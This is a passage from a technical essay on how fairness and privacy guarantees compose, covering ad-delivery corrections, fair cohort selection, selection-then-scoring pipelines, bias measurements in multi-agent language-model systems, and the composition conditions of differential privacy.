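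Employers in the United States cannot easily copy this, because platforms do not let them target job advertisements by gender. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the campaigns on legal grounds.

Meta has instead built a correction into its auction, under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements. Its Variance Reduction System raises or lowers bids while a campaign runs, to bring the audience closer to the mix of eligible users. Under the settlement, the mismatch is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the audience and its share of eligible users. For gender, this mismatch must be at most 10% in 91.7% of housing advertisements with 1,000 or more views.

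In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same real advertisements with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the mismatch, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so a platform could comply by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. The researchers found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

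### How correcting a group average can still exclude mothers

All these corrections aim at averages for groups such as women. Dwork and Ilvento show that correcting such an average can leave the people who lost out no better off. Suppose a quarter of women are new mothers, and a seller of household goods outbids everyone for them. The jobs advertiser bids for every qualified person with probability 0.6 and faces no other competition. Men see the job advertisement with probability 0.6, but women see it with an average probability of 0.45. The advertiser notices the gap and raises its bidding probability for women to 0.8.

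| Chance of seeing the job ad | Men | All women | New mothers | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |
| After the correction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

Conditional parity between men and women now holds exactly, but new mothers still never see the advertisement. The correction has also created a gap between men and equally qualified women without young children. Fathers are unaffected because the seller of household goods did not target them.

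Checking more subgroups would reveal the problem only if the jobs advertiser knew who the mothers were. Employers often lack that information and may not be allowed to collect it, while a shop can legitimately use it to sell household goods. RandomizeThenClassify would protect mothers without identifying them. If the bids stayed the same and each advertiser were equally likely to be drawn, every qualified person would see the job advertisement with probability 0.3, half the probability men had before.

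## Selecting people in stages

Job applicants compete with each other for a fixed number of vacancies, much as the advertisers in the previous section competed for one person's attention. Suppose a company has one job and interviews applicants in the order they apply. It offers the job to each suitable applicant with probability 0.5 and stops once someone gets it. Four equally suitable applicants then have chances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, although the company's classifier treats all four alike. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends at a company often hear about its vacancies first, so the order is unlikely to be random.

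### Choosing a fixed number of people

The cohort selection problem is to choose exactly n people from a pool so that any two people's chances of selection differ by no more than their distance D. A lottery solves it but ignores merit. Dwork and Ilvento give two algorithms that make some use of an existing fair classifier, which scores each person by their chance of acceptance.

PermuteThenClassify works through the pool in random order:

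1. Shuffle the pool.
2. Run the classifier on each person in turn, and select those it accepts until the n places are full.
3. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, select all of them.

This is fair because any order is as likely as the same order with two people, u and v, swapped. The chance that u is selected in the first order differs from the chance that v is selected in the second by at most the difference in their scores. Averaging over all orders gives the same limit on the difference between their overall chances.

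WeightedSampling chooses a whole cohort at once:

1. List every possible cohort of n people.
2. Give each cohort a weight equal to the sum of its members' scores.
3. Draw one cohort with probability proportional to its weight.

This is fair only if the scores in the pool add up to at least 1. If one person has a score of 0.01 and everyone else has 0, only the cohorts containing that person have any weight, so that person is certain to be selected despite being barely different from the rest.

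There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100, and Dwork and Ilvento describe WeightedSampling as computationally demanding. Drawing one person with probability proportional to their score, then filling the other places by lottery, gives the same probabilities with less computation. This method also shows a weakness of WeightedSampling, since in a cohort of ten, nine of the places are filled without using the scores.

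Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to choose better cohorts than PermuteThenClassify, which fills many places arbitrarily if the classifier accepts too few people. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where WeightedSampling does worse. A company must choose two of three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Method | Chance for each candidate scoring 0.5 | Chance for the candidate scoring 1 | Expected total score |
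|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.375 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.542 | 0.917 | 1.458 |
| Shift and round | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |

The last row is their own algorithm. It achieves the highest expected total score possible while keeping the gap between any two people's selection chances no wider than the gap between their scores, and it does not need the metric. It first adds the same amount to every score, stopping at 1, or subtracts the same amount, stopping at 0, until the scores add up to the number of places. These adjusted scores are the selection chances. For two places and scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it adds 0.025 to each. The algorithm then takes two people at a time and randomly moves probability from one to the other, so that at least one of them reaches 0 or 1 while each person's chance stays the same on average.

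Even here, one person's chance of being selected depends on the other candidates. If the weakest of those four candidates improves from 0.1 to 0.3, everyone else's chance falls by 0.05. The cohort's expected total score also falls slightly, from 1.3175 to 1.2975, even though the pool has improved.

### When candidates arrive one at a time

Employers often have to answer each candidate before meeting the next. If candidates arrive in random order and the employer knows how many there will be, it can run PermuteThenClassify without the shuffle. If the employer knows the number but the order may favour some people, it can again use a lottery, by picking n positions in the queue at random beforehand.

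Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists if the order in which people arrive may favour some of them and the total number is unknown. Suppose a company must fill ten places. It cannot tell whether more than ten people will come, so it has to accept each of the first ten. An eleventh person then has no chance, however similar they are to the others.

Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this result by letting the company keep some candidates on hold until the end. Their algorithm groups people with similar scores and treats each group alike, which adds a small error to the fairness limit. With ten places and an error of 0.01, the company needs to keep only about 120 people on hold, however many apply. The guarantee on quality is weaker, because the expected total score could be up to 2.1 below the best possible, when the maximum for ten people is 10.

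### Quotas

An outside requirement on who is in the cohort can make fairness impossible even with full information. Suppose a college has 20 places and must give at least half of them to group A, which has 10 members. Group B has 50 members, and each person in A has five exact equals in B. The college has to admit everyone in A, which leaves 10 places for the 50 people in B. Their average chance of admission is 0.2, so at least one of them has a chance of 0.2 or less, while that person's equal in A has a chance of 1. The gap between those two people is at least 0.8 under any selection algorithm.

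Dwork and Ilvento also give a general limit on how much the average chances of groups A and B can differ. If each member of B can be matched to a similar member of A, with every member of A getting the same number of matches, the difference can be no more than the average distance between matched people. In one of their examples, a university chooses 550 students from 100 who can pay full fees and 1,000 who cannot, and the average distance is 0.15. Students who can pay can then fill at most about 11.6% of the places, slightly more than their 9.1% share of the pool.

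A college that must keep its quota can run PermuteThenClassify separately within each group. This treats people fairly compared with others in their own group, but the gap between the groups remains.

### Fair selection followed by fair scoring

Selection is often only the first stage. A company might hire a team and later promote its best performer. In their work on pipelines, Dwork and colleagues study what happens when people are judged relative to their cohort at the later stage.

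Suppose 100 equally qualified people form ten fixed teams of ten. A company hires one team at random, so everyone has a 0.1 chance of being hired. A manager then gives every member of the hired team the same score, which is their chance of promotion. The score is 1 for team 7 and 0 for any other team.

An auditor who checks the hiring finds that all 100 people have the same chance. An auditor who checks the scoring finds that all members of the hired team have the same score, whichever team it is. Neither auditor compares a member of team 7 with a member of team 3, because the two never appear in the same cohort.

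The size of the resulting gap depends on who is counted:

- Among those selected, members of team 7 have a promotion chance of 1 and everyone else has 0, so the gap is 1.
- Over everyone, members of team 7 have a chance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and everyone else has 0, so the gap is 0.1.

The figure over everyone suits a process with a single result that matters, such as résumé screening followed at once by interviews. But it shrinks as selection becomes more competitive. With 1,000 teams it would be 0.001, and people hired from two different teams could still have completely different careers. Dwork and colleagues imagine a job offer that includes the chance of promotion within a year. Two similar applicants might be equally likely to get an offer but be given very different chances of promotion. The figure among those selected reflects this difference, so it is more relevant when promotion comes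 long after hiring. It doesn't cover who was hired, however, so the selection stage still needs its own check.

Average chances can also hide a difference. Suppose Danielle's offer always states a 70% chance of promotion, while Charlie's states 100% seven times in ten and 0% otherwise. Their averages are equal, but only Charlie learns from his letter whether he will be promoted. Total variation distance detects this difference, but it also assigns the maximum distance of 1 to two people whose letters always state 70% and 71%. Dwork and colleagues therefore define a mass-moving distance, which allows small shifts in the scores before comparing the distributions. It is 0.6 for Charlie and Danielle, but at most 0.01 for the other pair.

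Unfairness grows gradually when independent decisions are repeated, but no useful limit on a pipeline's unfairness can be computed from the fairness of its stages. In the team example, D is 0 and both stages have a gap of 0, so any multiple of the stages' gaps is also 0, yet the gap among those selected is as large as it can be.

### How ordinary policies produce the gap

A manager who favours one team for no reason is an extreme case, but common pay and promotion rules can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five, whose members have these qualifications:

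- Team 1: Alice 0.8, Eve 0.8, Bob 0.7, Charlie 0.5 and Dan 0.2.
- Team 2: Frank 0.8, George 0.6, Julia 0.3, Ivan 0.2 and Harriet 0.1.

Each team promotes one person on average and favours the best qualified as far as fairness within the team allows. Alice has a 35% chance of promotion, while Frank, who is equally qualified, has 57%. Even George has a slightly better chance than Alice. If the company instead pays everyone on a team an equal bonus based on the team's average, the advantage reverses: Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40.

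A well-meant hiring policy can therefore backfire. Suppose a company has struggled to retain minority employees and places its most talented minority hires on the same team for mutual support. They then compete with each other for promotion, while talented majority employees on other teams face weaker rivals. Spreading the minority hires across teams avoids this, but if bonuses depend on a team's average performance, they earn less than equally talented colleagues on stronger teams.

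The same effect can hide deliberate discrimination. An employer can restrict WeightedSampling to a list of "acceptable" cohorts, as a college might do to get a balanced class. Under mild conditions on how often each person appears in the list, the employer can find weights that make everyone's chance of selection fair. But the list could consist mostly of teams whose best-qualified member is not from a minority. Comparing the teams' average quality would not reliably expose this.

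### Selection that allows for later scoring rules

Dwork and colleagues argue that testing the whole pipeline as a single unit gives little guidance on how to design each stage, and that any change in pay policy would require a new test. The manager who sets bonuses may not know that software screened the résumés.

They fix this by making the selection stage robust, so that the pipeline stays fair under every scoring rule in a family declared in advance. The selection designer needs only a limit, for any two people and any two cohorts, on how differently a permitted rule may score the first person in one cohort and the second person in the other. An overestimate of that limit also works, though it restricts selection more. The company can choose or change its rule later, as long as the rule stays within the limit and the company does not choose it in reaction to who was selected. For example,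 the company may not switch to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have received the largest one.

The selection stage must then give similar people similar chances of ending up in similar cohorts, which is harder for some families of rules than for others.

If the rules ignore the cohort and score each person on their own merits, any fair selection method is robust.

A broader family lets scores depend on the cohort, but requires that if one person takes another's place, the newcomer's score is within D of the score the other would have had. With 100 equal people, this rules out favouring team 7, because the company could turn team 3 into team 7 one replacement at a time without changing the score. It does allow the promotion rule that hurt Alice, since Frank would have had the same 35% in her place. The selection stage has to prevent that gap, and PermuteThenClassify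 does this by giving Alice and Frank the same chance of joining any particular set of colleagues. Dwork and colleagues prove that PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling both keep the gap over everyone within D for every rule in this family.

Giving equally good people the same chance of selection does not guarantee them the same chance of promotion afterward. Suppose the shift-and-round algorithm must choose two of four people, each with a chance of 0.5. Gina and Hal are equally good, Ivy is stronger and Jack is weaker. If the list runs Gina, Ivy, Hal, Jack, the algorithm selects exactly one of the first two and one of the last two. Gina's teammate is then equally likely to be Hal or Jack, while Hal's is equally likely to be Gina or Ivy. If the stronger teammate wins promotion with probability 0.75, and equally good teammates each have a 0.5 chance, Gina's chance of promotion once selected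 is 0.625 and Hal's is 0.375. Shuffling the list first would remove this gap for people with identical scores.

### What robustness costs

Fairness among those selected is harder to achieve, and WeightedSampling does not guarantee it, even up to a constant factor. Dwork and colleagues propose the Conditioning Mechanism for the replacement family:

1. Give each person a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people.
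2. Include each person independently, with probability equal to their weight.
3. If at least n people are included, choose n of them at random. Otherwise start again.

The weights should add up to at least 1.5n, so that few attempts fail. For cohorts of fewer than twelve, under the general proof, two people's weights can differ by only D/13, which leaves little room to reward merit. This limit is stricter than many pools need. If a company chooses 10 people from 100 and all the weights are near 0.15, an attempt succeeds about 94% of the time, and the weights can differ by about 0.94D. A more serious limitation is that the proof bounds the mass-moving distance among those selected only by 24D, which is informative only for people less than about 0.04 apart.

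The guarantee is stronger for rules that consider only how many people of each quality level are in the cohort. The company can then fix the composition of a team and use any fair method to choose within each level. Suppose a pool has 20 senior and 80 junior people, everyone within a level is identical, and the levels are 0.3 apart. With a team of four seniors and six juniors, the selection chances are 0.2 and 0.075, a gap of 0.125, and the pipeline is fair by both measures with no loss. A team of eight seniors and two juniors would have a gap of 0.375, which exceeds the limit of 0.3 for the same reason a quota does. The company also has less freedom over pay, because these rules must give people of the same level the same score whenever their teams have the same composition.

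For some families of rules, no selection method is robust. Suppose a company chooses two of three equal people, a, b and c, and later gives both members of the pair the same score: 0 for a and b, 1 for a and c, and 0.5 for b and c. Selection is fair only if each pair has a 1/3 chance of being chosen, but then the average scores among those selected are 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.75 for c. To be fair at both stages, the company has to exclude such rules or change which pairs are possible.

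These results cover one selection stage followed by one scoring stage, with the same metric for both. Dwork and colleagues leave open what happens when the metrics differ, as they might if a company hires engineers for technical skill and later promotes one to manager. They also leave open whether the approach extends to rankings, which many employers use even though a strict cutoff can separate two nearly identical people.

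## Measuring fairness in a system of several models

The theorems in the preceding sections prove that fair components can form an unfair system, but they do not show how often this happens with ordinary data or how large the resulting unfairness usually is. Researchers have measured both in recommender systems, ensembles of classifiers and, more recently, groups of language models. Nearly all of these studies use group fairness, because there is no agreed similarity metric for borrowers or job applicants.

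### Rankings that multiply several scores

A website might rank books by multiplying the probability that a reader clicks on a book by the predicted rating from readers who click on it. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google, uses this design to show how two balanced rankings can combine into an unbalanced one.

| Book | Author | Click score | Rating score | Product |
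|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| D | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

If the page has room for two books, ranking by either score alone would select one book from each group. Ranking by the product selects C and D, both by white authors. Each group averages 0.25 on each score, but A and B are each strong on one score and weak on the other, so their products are lower. Separate teams often build the two components, and neither team could find this problem by auditing its own scores.

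Wang and colleagues also proved that balance carries over under certain conditions. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each component's log scores are spread symmetrically around their median in each group, and so are the sums of the log scores, then the medians add, because the mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal and means add. If the two groups also have the same median log score on each component, their medians on the product are equal, and neither group crowds the other out of the top half of the list. The four books do not meet these conditions because the two groups' median log scores differ. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of 0.1 and 0.4 is 0.2, while the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.3 is about 0.245. The squares of these midpoints are the final products, 0.04 and 0.06.

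For a deployed recommender, they measured how often the system ranks an item the user clicked above an item from the other group that the user did not click. The system is fair if this accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item comes from. If both components are fair and order every such pair the same way, the combined system is also fair, because the product of their scores keeps that order.

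Wang and colleagues simulated repairs before retraining anything, to find out how much fixing individual components could achieve. They gave each item in one group the score of the equally ranked item in the other group, recomputed the product and measured the remaining gap. For the recommender, they used a variant that matches the score differences between clicked and unclicked items. In the first three rows below, the gap is the difference between the groups' shares of total exposure, weighted toward positions near the top of the list. In the last row, it is the difference in accuracy.

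| Data | Original gap | Best single repair | All components repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, independent scores | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.037 |
| Simulated, opposed scores in one group | 0.540 | 0.464 | 0.252 |
| German credit records, men and women | 0.216 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Google recommender | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.022 |

In the simulation with opposed scores, items in one group that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. Few of them reached the top of the combined list, even after each component treated the groups alike. A cruder repair, which equalised only the groups' averages and spreads, left a gap of 0.390 when applied to both components, but 0.231 or 0.153 when applied to just one, depending on which. Repairing a second component can therefore undo part of the benefit of repairing the first.

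The researchers then retrained the recommender's three components with a penalty for unfairness. Applying the penalty to one component left a gap of 0.067 to 0.088, and applying it to all three left a gap of 0.013. This is good evidence that separate teams can sometimes fix a system without coordinating, but it comes from a single recommender whose components mostly agreed with each other.

### Ensembles of classifiers

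An ensemble combines several classifiers' predictions for the same task. In *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) tested 168 ensembles on four datasets, taking most of the models from Kaggle, a data science competition website. In one ensemble of nine classifiers, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 20.3 percentage points. Dropping two classifiers that were fair on their own reduced the difference to 14.8 points.

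The rule for combining predictions also mattered. In an ensemble that predicted income, averaging the classifiers' probabilities produced a gap of 14 points, while a majority vote produced a gap of 7. One of the four classifiers, a decision tree, almost always gave a probability of 0 or 1. If the other three give someone a probability of 0.4 and the tree gives 1, the average is 0.55 and the ensemble predicts yes, although three of the four classifiers would vote no. The tree was also the least fair of the four, so averaging gave its bias extra weight. In at least one other ensemble, averaging was fairer than voting.

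Gohar and colleagues found that changing how they split the data between training and testing affected fairness measures more than accuracy, especially in small datasets. Results from a single split can therefore make an ensemble look fairer than it is.

### Language models that discuss a decision

Language models can also revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) formed groups of three from ten models made by five companies. Twelve groups predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight groups judged the credit risk of 763 German bank customers. The models either responded to each other from the start or drafted answers alone and then revised them after reading the other drafts. Discussion lasted up to five rounds and nearly always ended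 in agreement.

The table shows three of the groups that predicted income. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions.

| Models | Gap of each model alone | Gap after open discussion | Gap after drafting and revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
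| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was less fair than any of its members, and the second was fairer than all of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members' biases. But the differences are small for a test of this size, and Madigan and colleagues report no margins of error. If a third of the 488 people are women, as in the full dataset, changing the predictions for about three women would move the gap from 0.115 to 0.133.

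Across all the groups, discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly compared with a member working alone. The median change was a 3% reduction for income and an 8% reduction for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

They also report that discussion increased bias by up to a factor of ten, but that figure depends on which member they compare the group with. In the group with Grok 4, the gap in precision (the share of "high income" predictions that were right) was 0.256 after open discussion. This is much larger than the gap of 0.023 for Grok 4 alone, but Claude Sonnet 4 alone had a gap of 0.277, so the group in effect ended up with a bias that one of its members already had.

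### Planting a bias and following it

A planted bias is easier to trace than a natural one. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which secondary-school students would fail a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, and in other runs to favour male students. The results concern education rather than credit or income.

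They measured how far the instruction moved the system's decisions:

shift = (b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d),

where b is the predicted failure rate without the instruction, r is the rate with it, f is the favoured group and d is the other group. Suppose the system originally predicts that 30% of each group will fail. If the instruction changes this to 20% of girls and 35% of boys, the shift is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Any gap that existed beforehand cancels out.

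Their largest system worked as follows:

1. An explanation agent summarises patterns in the data.
2. A prediction agent uses the summary to estimate each student's risk of failing.
3. A conventional classifier, which no prompt can influence, makes its own estimate.
4. If the two estimates lead to the same decision, the system uses the classifier's estimate. Otherwise a judge agent decides.

The researchers biased the explanation, prediction and judge agents one at a time, then all together. These are the results for mathematics students when the instruction favoured girls:

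| Model used for all three agents | Sum of the three separate shifts | Shift with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects, but only Gemini 3 shows this clearly. The excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, and the other three models had a joint effect smaller than the sum. All of these figures are rough because the test set had about 79 students.

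The system's design explains how the joint effect can be so large. When a biased prediction agent contradicts the classifier, the case goes to the judge, and an unbiased judge can overrule the agent. A biased judge has little influence if the prediction agent and the classifier rarely disagree. When both agents are biased, the prediction agent creates disagreements and the judge settles them in favour of the same group, an effect that testing agents one at a time would miss.

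The classifier was nevertheless a useful safeguard. When only the prediction agent was biased, the average shift was 74% smaller than in a simpler system without the classifier and judge. For Gemini 3, the shift fell from 0.476 to 0.077.

### Changing the order of the agents

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety and fairness depend on how agents are connected, rather than on how capable or well aligned each one is. They tested this on 5,760 synthetic loan applications, which covered every combination of twelve names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) ran on the same model with different instructions. Each agent read the application and all earlier opinions, and the last agent made the decision. Four agents can speak in 24 orders.

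| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

These figures come from the summary table in the paper's appendix. The main text first gives a range of 67% to above 95% for the small model and a spread of 14 points for large ones, but later gives spreads of 59 and more than 21 points, which match the appendix. Chance cannot explain spreads this large, because random variation in an approval rate over 5,760 applications is less than one point.

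Bajaj and colleagues also claim that order matters at least as much for larger models, but their table shows a much smaller spread for the two large models. They have better evidence that large models defer to each other. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected some of each other's errors, while agents using large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

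The table covers all applicants together, and no table gives the gap between demographic groups for each order. These results therefore show that order changes how many people get loans, but not that it changes who is treated unfairly.

In their other design, the four agents decide independently, so order has no effect, and a judge running on the same model combines their answers. With the small Llama model, this committee approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approving nearly everyone almost guarantees equal approval rates. If two groups are the same size and the system rejects 1.7% of all applicants, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 3.4 points, even if every rejection falls on one group. The committee met the fairness standard but was nearly useless for judging credit. With the larger Llama model, it approved about 75% of applicants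 with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

All three models date from 2024, and the synthetic applications lack the detail and errors of real ones. These effects may be much larger or smaller in current systems.

### When the measure misleads

Bias can be measured without comparing groups. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave chains and networks of agents 70 scenarios, such as a visa application, and had them divide a probability of 1 among three candidates in each. The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an equal split and rises as the split becomes less equal. It is 0.267 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.4 for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

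The coefficient rose as opinions passed between agents in every arrangement tested. In one network, it ended at twice the first agent's level with GPT-4o mini and rose by 20% with DeepSeek-R1. Mixing the two models gave a result in between.

This shows that agents become more decisive as they read each other's reasons, but not that they discriminate. A system that always chose one candidate with certainty, but favoured each group equally often, would have the highest possible coefficient and no gap between groups. The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender. A separate count of final choices gives more direct evidence of discrimination. In that count, a chain running on DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

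Li and colleagues also showed that background text can easily change a decision. A chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had treated the candidates in one visa scenario about equally. When a sentence was added saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements, the chain favoured the youngest candidate, and each agent strengthened the previous agent's preference.

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment during the process. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made versions of real résumés that differed only in a cue such as a name, a university or a career gap. Committees of agents screened the résumés, and other committees made the final decision on those that passed. In 311,494 recorded cases with three newer models, final hiring rates were often similar across versions, but agents expressed more suspicion about candidates with career gaps and more often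 asked to investigate them.

The researchers then wrote instructions to correct these patterns, for example by requiring job-related evidence before an agent treats a career gap as a risk. Their combined measure of unequal treatment fell by 72.3%, while the overall hiring rate changed by only 1.86 points. The measure is based partly on keywords and on requests for investigations that nobody carried out, so it does not show how much harm candidates would suffer. An employer can still use it to spot suspicions about candidates that might affect who gets hired if there were fewer vacancies.

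### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a way to test a system before using it. Take a lender with four agents that assess loan applications:

1. Name the final outcome and set the largest acceptable gap in advance. Here the outcome is whether an applicant gets a loan on affordable terms, not what any one agent recommends.
2. Run the same applications through each agent alone and through the whole system, several times. Include matched applications that differ in only one attribute, and any background documents the agents will read in normal use.
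3. Change the order of the agents and the rule that combines their answers, and remove agents one at a time. Report the worst result as well as the result for the planned design.
4. Check that the system is still useful. Compare approval rates for strong and weak applicants, and error rates for each group.
5. Repeat the comparison for subgroups. In the earlier advertising example, men and women had equal average chances of seeing a job advertisement, but new mothers never saw it.
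6. If the gap is too large, replace the agents' outputs with repaired ones, separately and together, to find out which changes would help most. Records of the intermediate steps help to locate the cause.

The test needs more people than most of these studies used. If the lender approves about 80% of applicants and tests n people from each of two groups, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/n). With 244 people in each group, about the size of the income test by Madigan and colleagues, the standard error is 0.036, so a fair system could easily show a gap of several percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 requires 3,200 people in each group.

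Matched applications give more precise results because only the pairs with different decisions affect the gap. If the decisions differ in 4% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is at most √(0.04/1000), or about 0.006. With two unmatched groups of 1,000, it would be 0.018.

Testing many designs also produces differences by chance. If the standard error of each gap is 0.01 and the lender tests all 24 orders on separate samples, the largest and smallest gaps will typically differ by about 0.04 even if order has no effect. A lender that chooses the order with the smallest gap should therefore confirm the result on new applications. Six agents can speak in 720 orders, which may be too many to test. For Qwen, Bajaj and colleagues instead chose eight orders in which each role spoke first at least twice and last at least twice.

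Subgroups quickly become small as attributes are combined. The 5,760 synthetic applications contain 192 combinations of name, visa status and age, with only 30 applications each. At that size, the standard error of an approval rate is about 0.07. The lender should decide beforehand which subgroups matter most and create extra applications for them.

Matched applications are also limited to showing how the system reacts when only the applicant's name changes. If members of one group more often have short credit histories, a system that penalises short histories too heavily could reject many of them and still pass every matched test. The lender therefore also needs a representative sample of real applications, with later repayment records where they exist, to check whether the system's reasons for rejecting people predict default.

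## Testing whether a definition will compose

A hospital that tracks privacy loss can account for a new release by adding its loss to the total, while a lender that relies on tests of its whole system has to repeat them whenever it adds or replaces an agent. Before building a system on another definition, a designer can check whether it has the features of differential privacy that the proof behind the hospital's sum depends on.

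### Conditions in the privacy proof

Suppose a hospital publishes an answer y1 and then an answer y2, and chooses the second query after seeing y1. For two databases x and x′ that differ in one person,

Pr[y1, y2 | x] / Pr[y1, y2 | x′] = (Pr[y1 | x] / Pr[y1 | x′]) × (Pr[y2 | x, y1] / Pr[y2 | x′, y1]).

Each factor on the right is at most e^ε for its own release, so the losses add. Six conditions make this argument work in its familiar form:

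- Any observer: the bound holds whatever else someone knows, including y1.
- Every output: the bound covers everything the component releases.
- Same comparison: every component compares databases that differ in one person.
- Additive losses: the total is the sum of the separate losses.
- Fresh randomness: each component draws its own noise.
- Weaker claim: the system may promise less than its parts, by a stated amount.

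The proof requires the guarantee to hold for any observer, because the last factor is computed for someone who already knows y1. The second release must also use fresh randomness. If it reused the first one's noise, y1 could reveal that noise, and the last factor could be infinite even though each release is private on its own. The guarantee must cover every output, because an error message or a refusal would otherwise add a factor with no proven bound. Finally, the combined guarantee must be allowed to be weaker than the individual ones. Repeating a release doubles its worst-case loss, so requiring two releases with ε = 0.1 to stay within 0.1 together would exclude ordinary releases.

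The other two conditions are helpful but not necessary. Suppose one count protects a patient's whole record and another protects a single hospital visit, each with ε = 0.1. For a patient with 20 visits, the second count's loss could reach 2, so the two counts together have a loss of at most 2.1. The proof needs only that each component's guarantee limits the ratio for the same two databases. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) handles such mixtures by giving each release its own distance between databases and then combining the distances. For Gaussian noise, the squares of the distances add.

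Addition is also only one way to compute a total from the parts. For multiplicative fairness under OR, the total is the largest of the separate losses.

These conditions are useful for screening definitions because, as *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out, the composition and post-processing theorems follow from the definition of differential privacy and hold for any algorithm that satisfies it. This proof is unavailable for a definition that fails a condition, but the definition may still compose for some other reason.

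### Weaker privacy definitions

For privacy, there is also a partial result in the other direction. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove that any privacy measure meeting four requirements is equivalent to differential privacy, if the data holder can collect more data. The requirements are:

- Reordering the records, or relabelling their possible values, does not make an algorithm less private.
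- A private algorithm does not let an attacker recover nearly all the records.
- The total loss grows more slowly than the number of releases, as it does under advanced composition.
- With k times as much data, an algorithm can do the same job at about 1/k of the loss.

The proof starts with an algorithm whose output changes noticeably when it receives a fresh sample from the same population. An attacker runs many copies of it on one dataset, each after a different random relabelling of the possible values. Each copy provides a little evidence against every dataset that differs substantially from the true one. Running slightly more copies than there are records is enough to identify nearly all the records. If the total loss grows slowly as copies are added, and a measure assigns each copy a small enough loss, then the whole collection would count as private under that measure even though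 it reveals almost the entire dataset.

Several researchers have proposed weaker definitions that protect people only in typical databases. Blanc and colleagues note that some of these definitions do compose, but with losses that grow in direct proportion to the number of releases. That does not meet the requirement for slower growth.

A definition can compose well without protecting anyone. Blanc and colleagues construct a measure that assigns an algorithm a loss proportional to the number of records it publishes. These losses add up easily, but an algorithm that publishes the first half of the database counts as private under the measure.

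The equivalence applies only to algorithms that learn from independent samples of a population, and the conversion may require far more data and may take too long to run. Pure differential privacy falls outside the theorem because its worst-case losses grow in direct proportion to the number of releases.

### Which condition fails for fairness

For one decision about one person, individual fairness looks much like differential privacy, because it limits the difference between two people's chances of every possible outcome and assumes nothing about what an observer knows. Which of these conditions fails depends on how decisions are combined.

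| Combination | Condition that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OR or AND within one task | Weaker claim | The final outcome has to meet the original limit D |
| AND across tasks | Same comparison | The outcome's metric may allow less than the components' metrics |
| Competition, ties ignore the person | Same comparison | The other task's metric affects the outcome |
| Competition, bid amounts settle ties | Every output | The guarantee covers only whether an advertiser bids |
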